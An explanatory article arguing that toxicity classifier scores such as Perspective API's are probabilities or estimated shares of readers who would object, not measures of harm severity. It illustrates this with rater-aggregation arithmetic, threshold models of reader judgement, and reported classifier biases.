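# Misreading toxicity probabilities as degrees of harm severity

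## What a toxicity score measures and what severity means

A toxicity classifier is a program that takes a piece of text and returns a toxicity score between 0 and 1, which estimates how likely a reader is to call the text toxic. News sites use the scores to sort reader comments, social scientists use them to study online abuse, and AI developers use them to filter training data and grade what their models write. People often mistake the score for a measure of how toxic or harmful the text is.

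Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, makes the best-known toxicity classifier, Perspective API. According to a passage from its documentation that a user copied into a GitHub thread, the comment "You are an idiot" may get a score of 0.8, meaning that 8 out of 10 people would perceive it as toxic. The score estimates how many people would find the comment toxic, not how severe it is. Most readers would consider this insult far less severe than a death threat, even if nearly all of them agreed that it was toxic. Packt's *What is in the data?*, a tutorial on Jigsaw's data, confuses the two when it describes the raters' version of this number as the "degree of toxicity", with 1 as the maximum.

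### Perspective API and its relatives

Jigsaw released Perspective in February 2017 and tested it with The New York Times, The Guardian, The Economist and Wikipedia, according to Nieman Lab's *This tool from Google parent Alphabet tries to tackle toxic comments* (2017). Developers send Perspective a text over the internet, and it returns scores. Jigsaw counts a comment as toxic if it is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to drive someone out of the discussion. Toxicity is the main attribute, Jigsaw's term for a label, and Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* lists six more: severe toxicity, insult, profanity, identity attack, threat and sexually explicit. Each attribute has its own score, and every score, including the one for severe toxicity, is a probability.

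The service was free and covered 18 languages. At its peak it handled 500 million requests a day, according to Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*. Based on a survey of 241 papers, they call it the de facto standard for measuring toxicity. Researchers also built it into RealToxicityPrompts and HELM, two benchmarks that many developers have used to compare language models.

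In its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Jigsaw set 31 December 2026 as Perspective's last day of service and offered no help with migration. It said that AI capabilities have evolved and that demand for a standalone tool of this kind has fallen. Perspective's scores will remain in published papers and in the datasets that developers filtered with them. Hartmann and colleagues have released scores for 5.9 million text snippets so that people can keep studying them.

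The tools that remain return the same kind of number. Detoxify is a set of free classifiers that Laura Hanu built at the company Unitary and trained on data from three Jigsaw competitions. The user in the GitHub thread had asked whether Detoxify's scores are probabilities like Perspective's or "represent the extent of the toxicity", and was told that they are probabilities too. Guard models, such as Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma, are language models trained to label prompts or responses as safe or unsafe. They apply a written policy instead of a fixed definition of toxicity, but a developer who wants a number from one usually takes the probability that the model gives to the answer "unsafe". That probability can be close to 1 even when the text breaks a rule only in a trivial way.

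### How raters' answers become a score

The raw material is a set of human judgements. For Civil Comments, an archive of about two million comments from news sites, Jigsaw showed each comment to a handful of paid raters and asked them to rate its toxicity. notebook.community's *Conversations Toxicity Detection* reproduces the description of the data that Jigsaw wrote for a competition on Kaggle, a site that hosts machine-learning contests. Raters had four answers to choose from:

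- **Very toxic**: a "very hateful, aggressive, or disrespectful comment", one very likely to make the rater leave the discussion or give up on sharing a view.
- **Toxic**: a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment", one somewhat likely to have that effect.
- **Hard to say**
- **Not toxic**

*Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, by Jigsaw researchers (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019), confirms the four options and adds that the labelling followed the guidelines Jigsaw had published for Perspective. The information page for Unitary's *unbiased-toxic-roberta*, one of the Detoxify models, gives the same wording. So at this first stage the labels do distinguish degrees of toxicity, though the scale is slightly muddled because "very toxic" differs from "toxic" both in how hostile the comment is and in how likely it is to drive the rater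 away.

The grade goes at the next step. Jigsaw merged the two toxic answers and recorded, for each comment, the share of ratings that fell in either:

target = (number of "very toxic" + number of "toxic") / number of all ratings

If five of ten raters answer "toxic", the score is 0.5 whether the other five answer "hard to say" or "not toxic", because a "hard to say" answer adds to the total number of raters but not to the number who answered "toxic".

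Suppose ten raters read two comments. For comment A, eight answer "toxic" and two "not toxic". For comment B, eight answer "very toxic" and two "not toxic". Both comments get a target of 0.8. A classifier that learned these targets perfectly would give A and B the same score, although eight raters found B very hateful, aggressive or disrespectful and none thought that of A. A third comment, C, which all ten raters call "toxic" rather than "very toxic", would get a target of 1.0, higher than B's.

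The individual ratings still contain what the merging threw away. Goyal, Rosen and colleagues (2022), in *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, a study from Google and Jigsaw, kept the grades by coding the answers as numbers: −2 for very toxic, −1 for toxic, 0 for unsure and 1 for not toxic. Averaging the ratings of the three comments on that coding, where lower is worse, gives a different picture:

| Comment | Ten ratings | Target for the toxicity score | Mean grade |
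|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 toxic, 2 not toxic | 0.8 | −0.6 |
| B | 8 very toxic, 2 not toxic | 0.8 | −1.4 |
| C | 10 toxic | 1.0 | −1.0 |

B is now the worst of the three and A the mildest. This coding makes the step from "not toxic" to "toxic" twice as large as the step from "toxic" to "very toxic", and someone could reasonably prefer other spacings. But any coding that gives the two toxic answers different values will separate A from B, which the merged share cannot do.

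*"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue and Vance, 2026) found that 66% of the Civil Comments it studied had only four raters, fewer than the ten assumed above. With four raters, the only possible targets are 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. If 80% of all readers would call a comment toxic, four raters drawn at random will all call it toxic about 41% of the time, three of the four will about 41% of the time, and the target will be 0.5 or less the remaining 18% of the time. The target for a single comment is therefore a rough estimate of the reader share, the fraction of readers who would apply the label.

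A model then learns to predict the target from the text. Lees, Sorensen and colleagues (2022), in *A New Generation of Perspective API*, describe a version that Jigsaw trained on 38 million labelled records. Its main output is one value between 0 and 1, which they describe as a probability, and training minimises a loss called sigmoid cross-entropy. For a target y and a prediction p the loss is

L = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

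The slope of the loss with respect to p is (p − y) / (p(1 − p)), which is zero exactly when p equals y. The loss on a comment is therefore lowest when the model predicts the share of raters who called it toxic. If the model cannot distinguish two comments, the loss is lowest when it predicts the average of their targets, which is 0.8 for targets of 0.6 and 1.0. The loss does not reward the model for distinguishing comments that raters considered "toxic" from those they considered "very toxic", because y does not contain that information.

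The same merging occurs in newer methods. Yue and Vance asked five open language models the raters' four-way question and used the combined probability of the two toxic answers as each model's score. A model certain of "toxic" and one certain of "very toxic" would both give a score of 1.

### Three ways to read 0.8

People who know that the score is a probability can still disagree about what it is a probability of.

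Jigsaw's gloss on "You are an idiot" treats it as a reader share. Reporting on the release of the individual ratings, VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI* put the idea in a slightly different form: if 7 of 10 people rate a comment toxic, a system might predict a 70% likelihood that someone will find it toxic. The two forms agree as long as "someone" means one reader picked at random. (The chance that at least one reader in a large audience objects is much higher.)

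The share of readers who call a comment toxic also depends on who the readers are, so "8 out of 10 people" means 8 out of 10 people like the raters Jigsaw's contractors hired. Goyal and colleagues had three groups of American raters judge the same 25,500 comments: one group who identified as African American, one who identified as LGBTQ, and a control group who identified as neither. On about 12% of the comments, the African American group's mean toxicity grade differed from the control group's by at least a full point, and the figure for the LGBTQ group was nearly the same. People within a group also disagree. *Modeling Subjectivity (by Mimicking Annotator Annotation) in Toxic Comment Identification* (Dutta, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023) reports an agreement coefficient of 0.136 for toxicity among the original Civil Comments raters, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance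 would produce.

A score of 0.8 can also be read as the probability that the text belongs to the class of toxic texts, which requires a rule for what counts as toxic. In the Kaggle competition, Jigsaw counted a comment as toxic if at least half of its raters said it was. This class probability can differ greatly from the share of readers who would call the text toxic. Suppose there are 100 comments, and exactly 80% of readers would call each one toxic. The correct reader share for each comment is 0.8, but the correct class probability is 1 because every comment meets Jigsaw's threshold. Now suppose instead that everybody calls 80 of the comments toxic, nobody calls the other 20 toxic, and the model cannot tell the two groups apart. A score of 0.8 is then correct both as a class probability and as an average reader share, even though readers don't split 80/20 on any of the comments.

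The same ambiguity affects calibration, the usual test of a probability. A classifier is calibrated when its scores match observed frequencies, so that about 80% of the texts scored 0.8 carry the label. Whoever runs the test has to decide whether "carry the label" means that one random reader applied it or that a majority did. In the first of the two imaginary sets, the scores are calibrated under one of these definitions but not the other.

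The third reading takes the score as the model's confidence, which is high near 0 or 1 and low near 0.5. Jigsaw's guidance for moderators mixed this reading with the first. In the copy in ModsysML's *Google*, a page of notes for users of a moderation tool, a score of 0.9 means that 9 out of 10 people would consider the comment toxic, while scores between 0.3 and 0.7 mark comments "about which the model is uncertain". The second statement does not follow if the score is the share of readers who would consider the comment toxic, because a model can predict with high confidence that half of them will, and the score is then 0.5. A moderator would want to know which reading applies, since a second look may settle a case where the model was uncertain but not one where readers disagree.

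Hartmann and colleagues reject the reader-share interpretation. They argue that the score reflects the model's confidence, under an assumption that Jigsaw built in when it normalised the output against a dataset with equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic comments, and that it does not correspond to "prevalence, severity, or annotator agreement". Annotator agreement is closely related to reader share, because annotators agree when the share is near 0 or 1 and split when it is near 0.5, so this argument directly contradicts the 8-out-of-10 interpretation.

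The two accounts describe different stages. Jigsaw's explanation fits the training target, which is defined as a share of readers. Hartmann and colleagues describe the final score, after the model has generalised to text that no rater saw and Jigsaw has rescaled the result. Errors can enter between these stages, and some have. Hartmann and colleagues cite a test in which Perspective gave an abusive Hindi word 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97, a gap that differences between Hindi and English readers are unlikely to explain. Borkan and colleagues tested two versions of the classifier on simple template sentences. The first version ranked a harmless sentence containing the word "homosexual" below a toxic sentence without it only 43% of the time, which is worse than chance. A later version did so 91% of the time.

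Those cases show that, for particular languages and topics, the score can be badly wrong as an estimate of the share of readers who would call a text toxic. They do not show that it is wrong on average for, say, English news comments, and there the claim that the score matches no real quantity seems to go beyond the evidence. New ratings from the relevant readers would settle the question for any given collection of texts. Without them, it is fair to describe a score of 0.8 as "an estimate of the share of raters who would call this toxic", but "80% of people find this toxic" claims too much. There is no dispute about severity, since Jigsaw never described the score as a measure of it and Hartmann and colleagues deny that it is one.

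### Severity and risk

Severity is how bad a harm is if it occurs. It depends on how deeply the harm affects people, how long it lasts, and how many people it reaches. Hartmann and colleagues list the silencing of marginalised people, worse mental health, and violence among the consequences of online abuse. These harms differ greatly in severity, and each can be mild or grave depending on the case.

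The AI Act, the European Union's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, defines risk as the combination of the probability that a harm occurs and the severity of that harm. The definition does not prescribe a formula. Under the simplest one, multiplication, a 50% chance of a harm of size 2 and a 1% chance of a harm of size 100 both come to 1. Hardly anyone would handle these two situations in the same way, so both probability and severity matter.

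A toxicity score is the probability that a reader, shown the text, labels it "toxic". The first term in the definition of risk is the probability that somebody comes to harm, and the score is easily mistaken for it because it also ranges from 0 to 1. A rater who marks "You are an idiot" as toxic has usually not been harmed by it, and neither have two friends who say it to each other over a card game. Raters could not have identified the friends anyway, because, as Yue and Vance note, they saw each Civil Comment without the comment it answered. Conversely, few raters would be likely to label a courteous post toxic on its face if it gave a stranger's home address and suggested that people drop by, but the post could put the stranger in real danger.

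The score does not reliably track even the one effect named in Jigsaw's definition, which is making people leave a discussion. Raters guessed whether a comment would make them leave, and nobody checked whether anyone did. Hartmann and colleagues point to an experiment by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and others (2025), in which removing toxic content from people's social media feeds reduced the time they spent there. On balance, then, toxic posts had been keeping people on the site. Some readers may still have left because of those posts, and the definition holds for them, but a high score is not evidence that the audience as a whole will leave.

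The score doesn't work as the second term either. The merged answers don't distinguish comment A from comment B, and restoring the grades would only partly fix this. Raters grade perceived severity, which is how toxic a text seems to someone reading it on a screen. Their grades are evidence about harm, and often the best available, but much of what makes a harm severe is outside the text. A person who gets "You are an idiot" from one stranger will probably shrug it off. Getting the same sentence from four hundred accounts in one night would likely harm her much more, but each message would still score 0.8.

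## What one score can say about severity

Toxicity scores and severity are different but probably related. A moderator who opened the highest-scoring comments first would expect to find worse material than in a random selection. Jigsaw encourages this expectation on Perspective API's website, which describes the models as scoring a phrase on the "perceived impact the text may have in a conversation". *Towards Safer Social Media Platforms* (2025), which tests language models as moderators, calls the scores a "perceived likelihood" of offensive or harmful language, but uses them to sort its test material by severity. Whether that sorting is sound depends on why readers disagree about a text, and the exact conditions can be derived from a small model of how readers answer.

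### How severity turns into a score

Suppose each text has a perceived severity S, which is where a typical reader would place it on a graded scale. Individual readers place it higher or lower because they differ in sensitivity, background knowledge and mood. A reader calls the text toxic if the severity she perceives exceeds a threshold t. If the personal deviations follow a normal distribution around zero with standard deviation σ, then

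reader share = Φ((S − t) / σ)

Φ is the normal cumulative distribution function, which turns a distance in standard deviations into a proportion. For example, Φ(0) is 0.5, Φ(1) is 0.84 and Φ(2) is 0.977. The reader share therefore depends on how far the text lies above the threshold, relative to how much readers disagree about it. For now, we assume that the classifier is perfect and the score equals the reader share.

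Readers differ in their thresholds too. *Rating the Raters* (2026) fits a related model to hate speech ratings and gives each rater a separate parameter for the height of their threshold. *The Law of Categorical Judgment (Corrected)* (Rosner and Kochanski, 2009) also lets thresholds vary. The formula can account for this variation. If thresholds vary around t with standard deviation τ, and perceptions of the text vary independently with standard deviation ν, then σ = √(τ² + ν²). τ is the same for every text that a given group of readers judges, while ν depends on the text.

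The idea goes back to Louis Thurstone, a psychologist at the University of Chicago in the 1920s who wanted to measure qualities that have no physical unit, such as the excellence of handwriting. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, he supposed that a specimen makes a slightly different impression each time someone judges it, and he defined his scale so that these impressions form a normal distribution. He called its standard deviation the "discriminal dispersion" and noted that an ambiguous specimen has a large one. Thurstone's judges compared two specimens, whereas a toxicity rater compares one text with a private standard, so t takes the place of the second specimen.

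Thurstone applied the method to severity in *The Method of Paired Comparisons for Social Values*. He had 266 students read all 171 pairings of 19 offences and underline the more serious one in each. He used their choices to calculate a scale value and a dispersion for every offence. Seduction, then a crime, had a scale value of 2.27 and a dispersion of 0.44, while forgery had a scale value of 1.56 and a dispersion of 0.61. The difference between the scale values, divided by the combined dispersion, is 0.94, so the model predicts that 83% of students would call seduction worse. The actual figure was 82%, although the predictions for some other pairs were off by as much as 9 percentage points.

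Item response theory, the branch of statistics behind modern educational testing, uses the same curve. In *A Theory of Test Scores* (1952), Lord assumed that the probability of a correct answer rises with the examinee's ability along a cumulative normal curve. In the toxicity model, the text corresponds to the examinee, its severity to ability, and the threshold to the question's difficulty. Lord warned against treating a test score as ability plus a random error, because two tests of the same ability can produce score distributions with entirely different shapes for the same group of people. Researchers have since applied item response theory to online abuse, for instance in *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* (2020).

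### When scores rank severity

If σ is the same for every text, the best argument for reading scores as severity holds. Φ is an increasing function, so the score rises whenever S does, and sorting texts by score sorts them by perceived severity. Any distribution of personal deviations, normal or not, gives the same order, provided that it is the same for every text and leaves some readers on each side of the threshold.

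Equal σ is a reasonable approximation for some collections, such as a few hundred plain insults that strangers posted in one language on one site. Readers can understand these insults without further context, so they disagree mainly because some readers are more easily offended than others, and that kind of disagreement affects all the insults alike.

A more general version of the argument doesn't need raters to resemble each other. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues, 2025) assumes that each item has a true severity, that each rater perceives it in a personal way, and that a rater's probability of giving a harsher rating never falls as the severity she perceives rises. If perceived severity also never falls as true severity rises, then no rater is less likely to object to a more severe item. The share of raters who object therefore can't fall as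 severity rises, so a more severe item never scores below a milder one.

This strong result depends on the assumption that severity is the only property of an item that affects how a rater perceives it. Two equally severe texts must then look equally severe to the same rater. The assumption fails if one is an open threat and the other is a threat in a code the rater doesn't know.

### Saturation

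Even where σ is equal and the order is right, scores lose the ability to separate texts once nearly everyone agrees that they are toxic. With t = 0 and σ = 1:

| Perceived severity S | Score | Readers who would not call it toxic | Chance that four raters all call it toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.84 | 1 in 6 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.977 | 1 in 44 | 91% |
| 3 | 0.999 | 1 in 741 | 99.5% |
| 4 | 0.99997 | 1 in 31,600 | 99.99% |

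The step from S = 1 to S = 2 raises the score by 0.14, but the equally large step from S = 3 to S = 4 raises it by only about 0.001. No classifier is accurate enough for a difference of 0.001 to mean anything, and a classifier could hardly learn such a difference from the training data. Most Civil Comments had four raters, and four raters would almost always give a text at S = 3 and a text at S = 4 the same target of exactly 1.

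Lord (1952), in *The Relation of Test Score to the Ability Underlying the Test*, found that a test best separates people around a given level of ability when all its questions have a difficulty suited to that level. A test of simple sums can't rank mathematicians, because they all get full marks. Similarly, the question "Is this comment rude, disrespectful or unreasonable?" is very easy to answer about both a death threat and a detailed plan to carry one out, so the answers don't show which is more severe.

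People who give yes-or-no labels are never asked which of two things is more serious. Thurstone's students avoided this problem because they compared offences directly. Nearly all of them would presumably have said yes if asked whether homicide was serious, and yes again for rape. When they had to choose the more serious of the two, 56% chose homicide.

### Reversal

Saturation gives the worst texts nearly identical scores. Unequal σ can put texts in the wrong order of severity, even in the middle of the scale, where the scores look informative.

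A mild but clear insult with S = 1 and σ = 0.5 scores Φ(2), or 0.98. The typical reader finds a second text three times as far above the threshold, at S = 3, but readers understand it in such different ways that σ = 6. It scores Φ(0.5), or 0.69. Anyone who reads the scores as severity will deal with the insult first.

A spread of 6 is extreme, but the order flips well before that:

| Spread σ for the graver text (S = 3) | Its score | Compared with the insult's 0.98 |
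|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.999 | higher |
| 1.5 | 0.98 | equal |
| 2 | 0.93 | lower |
| 3 | 0.84 | lower |
| 6 | 0.69 | lower |

When two texts are both above the threshold, the graver one scores lower whenever its distance from the threshold, divided by its spread, is smaller than the other's. Here the graver text is three times as far from the threshold as the insult, which has a spread of 0.5, so the graver text scores lower if its spread is more than 1.5.

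Thurstone (1927), in *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, described the same effect with handwriting. He imagined two specimens of equal excellence, one easy to judge and the other ambiguous, and a third worse than both. Ambiguity brings votes closer to an even split, so he expected perhaps 90 or 95% of judges to prefer the clear specimen to the third, but only 70 or 80% to prefer the ambiguous specimen to it.

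Below the threshold, more disagreement among readers raises the score toward 0.5. A harmless text with S = −2 that confuses readers (σ = 4) scores 0.31, while a slightly prickly one with S = −0.5 on which they agree (σ = 0.25) scores 0.02. So a middling score can come from a grave text, a harmless one or a borderline one. Even if t is known, one score can't determine both S and σ. For example, 0.69 fits both S = 3 with σ = 6 and S = 0.5 with σ = 1.

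In this model, the score is above 0.5 exactly when S is above t, so increasing σ cannot move a text across 0.5. If one text scores 0.6 and another 0.4, the typical reader rates the 0.6 text higher, whatever the two spreads are.

### Texts that divide readers

Coded threats are the most worrying case. Most people would read "Lovely wooden porch you have" as a compliment, but someone whose neighbour's house burned down last week after a similar message would read it as a threat of arson. Suppose 30% of readers know the background and place the remark at 8, while the other 70% place it at −1, with a spread of 1 within each group. The average perceived severity is 1.7, higher than the mild insult's 1, but the score is only 0.41.

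This example also breaks the guarantee about 0.5, because the average is above the threshold but the score is below 0.5. Thurstone foresaw this problem in his 1920s paper on comparative judgment, where he thought it safe to assume a normal distribution across a group of judges only if the group "is not split in some curious way". When readers fall into two camps, S has to mean the median reader's view, and the median reader of the porch remark doesn't understand the situation. The recipient belongs to the informed 30%, and her view is surely better evidence of harm than the majority's.

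Slurs that members of a group use among themselves divide readers for a different reason. Everyone recognises the word, but some readers take it as affection and others as abuse. The result also depends on who is reading. Kumar, Kelley and colleagues surveyed 17,280 people for *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* and found that they differed in what they flagged.

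Missing context can make almost any text ambiguous. "You'll get what you deserve" could congratulate a hard-working student or threaten a witness. Raters who see only the sentence have to guess, and their guesses differ. Context would reduce σ and also move S, up for the witness and down for the student. There is some evidence that context changes raters' answers. Yue and Vance examined 9,903 replies from Civil Comments that Xenos and others had shown to new raters along with the comment being answered. These raters were 3.36 times as likely to call a reply toxic when it answered a toxic comment as when it answered a harmless one. For the original raters, who saw each reply alone, the ratio was 2.48.

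### No unit

A rise of 0.1 in a score can reflect different increases in severity, though people often treat it as a fixed amount of extra toxicity. In the model, with equal σ, going from 0.50 to 0.60 takes an increase in severity of 0.25σ. Going from 0.89 to 0.99 takes 1.10σ, more than four times as much.

If σ is the same for every score, applying the inverse of Φ to each score gives (S − t)/σ, a scale on which equal steps are equal steps in perceived severity. This doesn't work if σ varies, as another of Thurstone's examples shows. He considers three specimens, each better and more ambiguous than the one before. Although 71% of judges prefer the second to the first and 71% prefer the third to the second, the gap in quality between the second and third is one and a half times the gap between the first and second.

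Ratios of severity are harder to justify than differences because they depend on where the scale's zero is placed, and the readers' answers don't determine that. "Twice as toxic" therefore has no meaning as a statement about severity. Suppose one text scores 0.4 and another 0.8. With t = 0 and σ = 1, their severities are −0.25 and 0.84, and it makes no sense to call one of these twice the other. Moving the zero down ten units makes them 9.75 and 10.84, a ratio of 1.1. Thurstone put the zero of his crime scale at vagrancy because the students judged it the least serious offence. On that scale, seduction is about 1.5 times as serious as forgery. If he had put the zero one unit higher, it would have been about 2.3 times as serious, with every student's answers unchanged.

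In *Recalibrating classifiers for interpretable abusive content detection*, Vidgen, Staton and colleagues (2020) warn that a classifier score twice as high need not mean that a text is twice as likely to be abusive, or that the abuse is twice as strong. They propose to recalibrate scores by fitting a curve that converts them into observed frequencies. After recalibration, a score of 0.8 means that a text is twice as likely to be abusive as one scoring 0.4, but still not that the abuse is twice as strong.

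### Errors in the classifier

So far we have assumed that the score equals the share of readers who would call a text toxic. But real classifiers make mistakes, some of which depend on features of a text that have little to do with severity. These mistakes can reverse the ranking of two texts even if readers agree perfectly about both.

Yue and Vance found that language models wrongly treat the word "you" as a sign of toxicity. Claude Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, labeled "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you". Among comments that the raters considered non-toxic, Haiku flagged 12% of those without a "you" and 51% of those with four or more. For a single human rater, the figures were 6% and 10%. All seven models in the study had this bias. Even when each model flagged only as many comments as the raters had, its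 false-alarm rate was 3.3 to 5.1 times as high for comments with four or more words like "you" or "your" as for comments with none. A friendly reply that keeps addressing its reader could easily get a higher toxicity score than a contemptuous remark about somebody who isn't there.

Disagreement among readers explains little of this. Yue and Vance looked at comments that all four raters had called non-toxic. Haiku's flag rate on these comments rose by 0.93 percentage points with each level deeper into a reply thread, where people address each other more often. Yue and Vance estimate that differences in reader share would account for a rise of only 0.08 points.

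Other classifiers react to other surface features. In *Toxicity of the Commons*, Arnett, Jones and colleagues (2024) tried an existing toxicity classifier on digitised historical texts. It tended to give higher scores to passages with many capital letters, and it seemed oversensitive to words such as "fear" and "army". Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text, so a long message that opened politely and ended with a threat would have received the score of its opening. Hartmann and colleagues note that Perspective's documentation did not mention this limit.

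Hartmann and colleagues also report that Perspective over-flagged reclaimed slurs and systematically missed implicit hate speech, which readers need background knowledge to recognise. Human readers disagree about much the same texts, so both problems can affect the same score. A coded threat gets a lower score because many readers don't understand it, and the score may fall further because the classifier doesn't detect it.

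Scores are also comparable only if they come from the same version of a classifier. Jigsaw retrained Perspective without announcing every update. When researchers rescored the RealToxicityPrompts benchmark with a later version, about 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way, according to Hartmann and colleagues.

The guarantee about 0.5 applies to the reader share, and a raw score can be far from that share. Vidgen and colleagues had five trained annotators label 1,000 tweets sent to candidates in the 2017 British general election, with equal numbers from every part of Perspective's score range. Among tweets that scored about 0.7, the estimated probability that a majority of annotators would say "toxic" was only about 0.2. For these tweets, a raw score of 0.7 did not indicate that the typical reader placed a tweet above the threshold. Recalibration reduced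 the mean squared error on tweets held back for testing from 0.25 to 0.06. But a recalibration curve that rises throughout keeps the texts in the same order, so it cannot correct pairs that the raw scores ranked wrongly.

### Perceived severity and harm

Even an exact value of S would describe perceived severity, not harm. Thurstone defined the seriousness of an offence as its seriousness "as judged", and he accepted that his students' ranking might be quite wrong by an objective standard. The students placed all four sex offences on his list above every property offence, and 82% thought seduction worse than forgery. Many readers today would probably disagree, although the harm forgery does to its victims has hardly changed.

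Mishra and colleagues build the same distinction into their model. They treat true severity as something that can't be observed directly, and use either the judgements of trained raters following guidelines or the collective judgement of a crowd as a stand-in. A rater can track one closely and the other poorly, so the choice matters. Neither stand-in records what happened to the people a text was aimed at.

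### What a score supports

A single score supports a claim about how many readers would object to a text. Two scores support a claim about which text readers find more severe only if readers disagree about both texts to a similar extent and the classifier makes similar errors on both. The table applies this rule to common claims.

| Claim | What it requires |
|---|---|
| "About 70% of readers would call this toxic." | A score of 0.7 from a classifier that someone has calibrated as a reader share, on similar texts and with similar readers |
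| "This is extremely severe, because it scored 0.99." | More than a score can give, since a plain insult can also reach 0.99 |
| "More readers would call A toxic than B." | A higher score for A from the same version of the classifier, with no known bias between the two kinds of text and a gap larger than its usual error |
| "Readers find A more severe than B." | All of the conditions for the previous claim, and a similar spread of opinion about A and B; calibrated reader shares clearly on opposite sides of 0.5 will do instead of a similar spread, unless readers fall into camps |
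| "A is twice as toxic as B." | A scale of severity with a meaningful zero, which scores don't provide |
| "A does more harm than B." | Evidence about what the texts did to people |

The spread of opinion is the condition people are most likely to overlook, because the score doesn't show it. If several people have rated each text on a graded scale, their ratings show it directly. Otherwise, a moderator can ask whether a sensible reader who lacked some background could read either text completely differently. For two blunt insults scored 0.9 and 0.6, the answer is probably no, so it is reasonable to treat the one scored 0.9 as worse. If the text scored 0.6 is instead the remark about the porch, the answer is yes, and someone who knows the background should read the remark before anyone decides which message is worse.

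## Choosing and reading a severe-toxicity score

The ordinary toxicity score can't separate a crude insult from a death threat when nearly every reader objects to both. Perspective's severe-toxicity attribute partly solves this problem, but its score is still a probability. A severe-toxicity score of 0.9 means that a reader is likely to call the text severely toxic, not that the text is more severe than one that scores 0.6.

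Jigsaw's definition of severe toxicity, reproduced in the documentation of garak, a tool that tests language models for vulnerabilities, covers any "very hateful, aggressive, disrespectful comment" and others that are very likely to drive users away or silence them. Jigsaw says the attribute is "much less sensitive to more mild forms of toxicity", such as friendly swearing. A delighted curse at a friend's good news may get a high toxicity score but should get a low severe-toxicity score. The attribute therefore suits people who want to find serious abuse without sorting through rough language.

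### Where the labels come from

Jigsaw's description of the Civil Comments data, reproduced in Papers With Code 2's *Civil Comments*, defines every attribute as the fraction of raters who believed it applied. The dataset's documentation from TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, gives the same definition and lists severe toxicity among the seven labels. Neither explains which answer from a rater counted as "severe".

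The severe-toxicity label is almost certainly the share of raters who answered "very toxic", the top answer to the question about toxicity. Jigsaw's definition of the attribute repeats the wording of that answer almost exactly. Discourse, a company that makes forum software, also says the severe model learned from examples people had considered "very toxic". Some doubt remains because Borkan and colleagues mention that raters answered further questions about subtypes of toxicity, and Jigsaw's data description lists severe toxicity as a subtype. Anyone who has the data can check for comments with a higher value for severe toxicity than for toxicity. If the label is the share of "very toxic" answers, there should be none, because Jigsaw counted every "very toxic" answer towards both values.

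Hugging Face's *Jigsaw Unintended Bias in Toxicity Classification* prints the full text of the first comment in the training data, which ends "Really great idea, well done!" Four raters read it, and its toxicity and severe toxicity are both 0. The same is true of the sample row in Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for "civil_comments"*, a comment from the validation data whose full text is "The public test". A comment that one rater called "very toxic", two called "toxic" and one called "not toxic" would have a toxicity of 0.75 and a severe toxicity of 0.25.

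Jigsaw built the label differently for the Wikipedia comments in its 2018 competition. According to TensorFlow, each of the 223,549 comments has a severe-toxicity label of 1 if a majority of its raters chose that attribute and 0 otherwise. Suppose 30% of all readers would call a comment severely toxic. The ideal score from a classifier trained on the share of raters who chose the attribute is 0.30. With five raters, a majority would call the comment severely toxic only 16% of the time, so the ideal score from a classifier trained on majority labels is 0.16. If 70% of readers would call it severely toxic, the two ideal scores are 0.70 and 0.84. Unitary trained different Detoxify models on data from different competitions, so anyone who uses a severe-toxicity score from one of them should check whether it was trained on shares or majority labels.

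### How rare high values are

High values for severe toxicity hardly exist in Civil Comments. Duchêne, Jamet and colleagues (2023), in *A benchmark for toxic comment classification on Civil Comments dataset*, applied a cut-off of 0.5 to every attribute and counted the comments that passed:

| Attribute | Comments above the cut-off, out of about 2.0 million |
|---|---|
| Toxicity | 159,782 |
| Insult | 118,079 |
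| Identity attack | 14,761 |
| Obscene | 10,671 |
| Sexually explicit | 5,127 |
| Threat | 4,725 |
| Severe toxicity | 13 |

That is about one severely toxic comment for every 12,300 toxic ones. Duchêne and colleagues dropped the attribute from the labels their models had to predict, which seems sensible with 13 examples.

Raters must have chosen "very toxic" very rarely, even for comments that most of them called toxic. Of the 4,725 comments that passed the cut-off for threats, hardly any can have been rated "very toxic" by half of their raters, though many people would call any threat severe. Some of these threats may have been feeble or obviously unserious. Still, a low severe-toxicity value in this dataset is poor evidence that a comment was harmless.

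A classifier trained on these shares has almost no examples with high values, so even 0.3 could be among the highest scores it ever gives. A classifier trained on the Wikipedia labels, which are all 0 or 1, can reach high values more easily. It therefore makes more sense to compare a severe-toxicity score with the same classifier's scores on similar texts than with the top of the scale.

### A second threshold

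The threshold model from the previous section shows what the attribute adds. In that model, a reader calls a text toxic if its perceived severity exceeds a threshold, which we put at 0. Suppose that she calls it severely toxic if the severity she perceives exceeds a second threshold, at 2. The share of readers who do so is

severe share = Φ((S − 2) / σ)

With σ = 1 and a perfect classifier, the two scores are:

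| Perceived severity S | Toxicity score | Severe-toxicity score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.977 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.999 | 0.84 |
| 4 | 0.99997 | 0.98 |

Between S = 2 and S = 4, the toxicity score rises by only 0.02, while the severe-toxicity score rises by 0.48. At lower values of S, however, the severe-toxicity score barely distinguishes a harmless text from a borderline one. It also saturates at the high end, rising by about 0.001 from S = 5 to S = 6, so it can't show how much worse one atrocity is than another. The position of the second threshold is an assumption, and the Civil Comments counts suggest that real raters set theirs very high.

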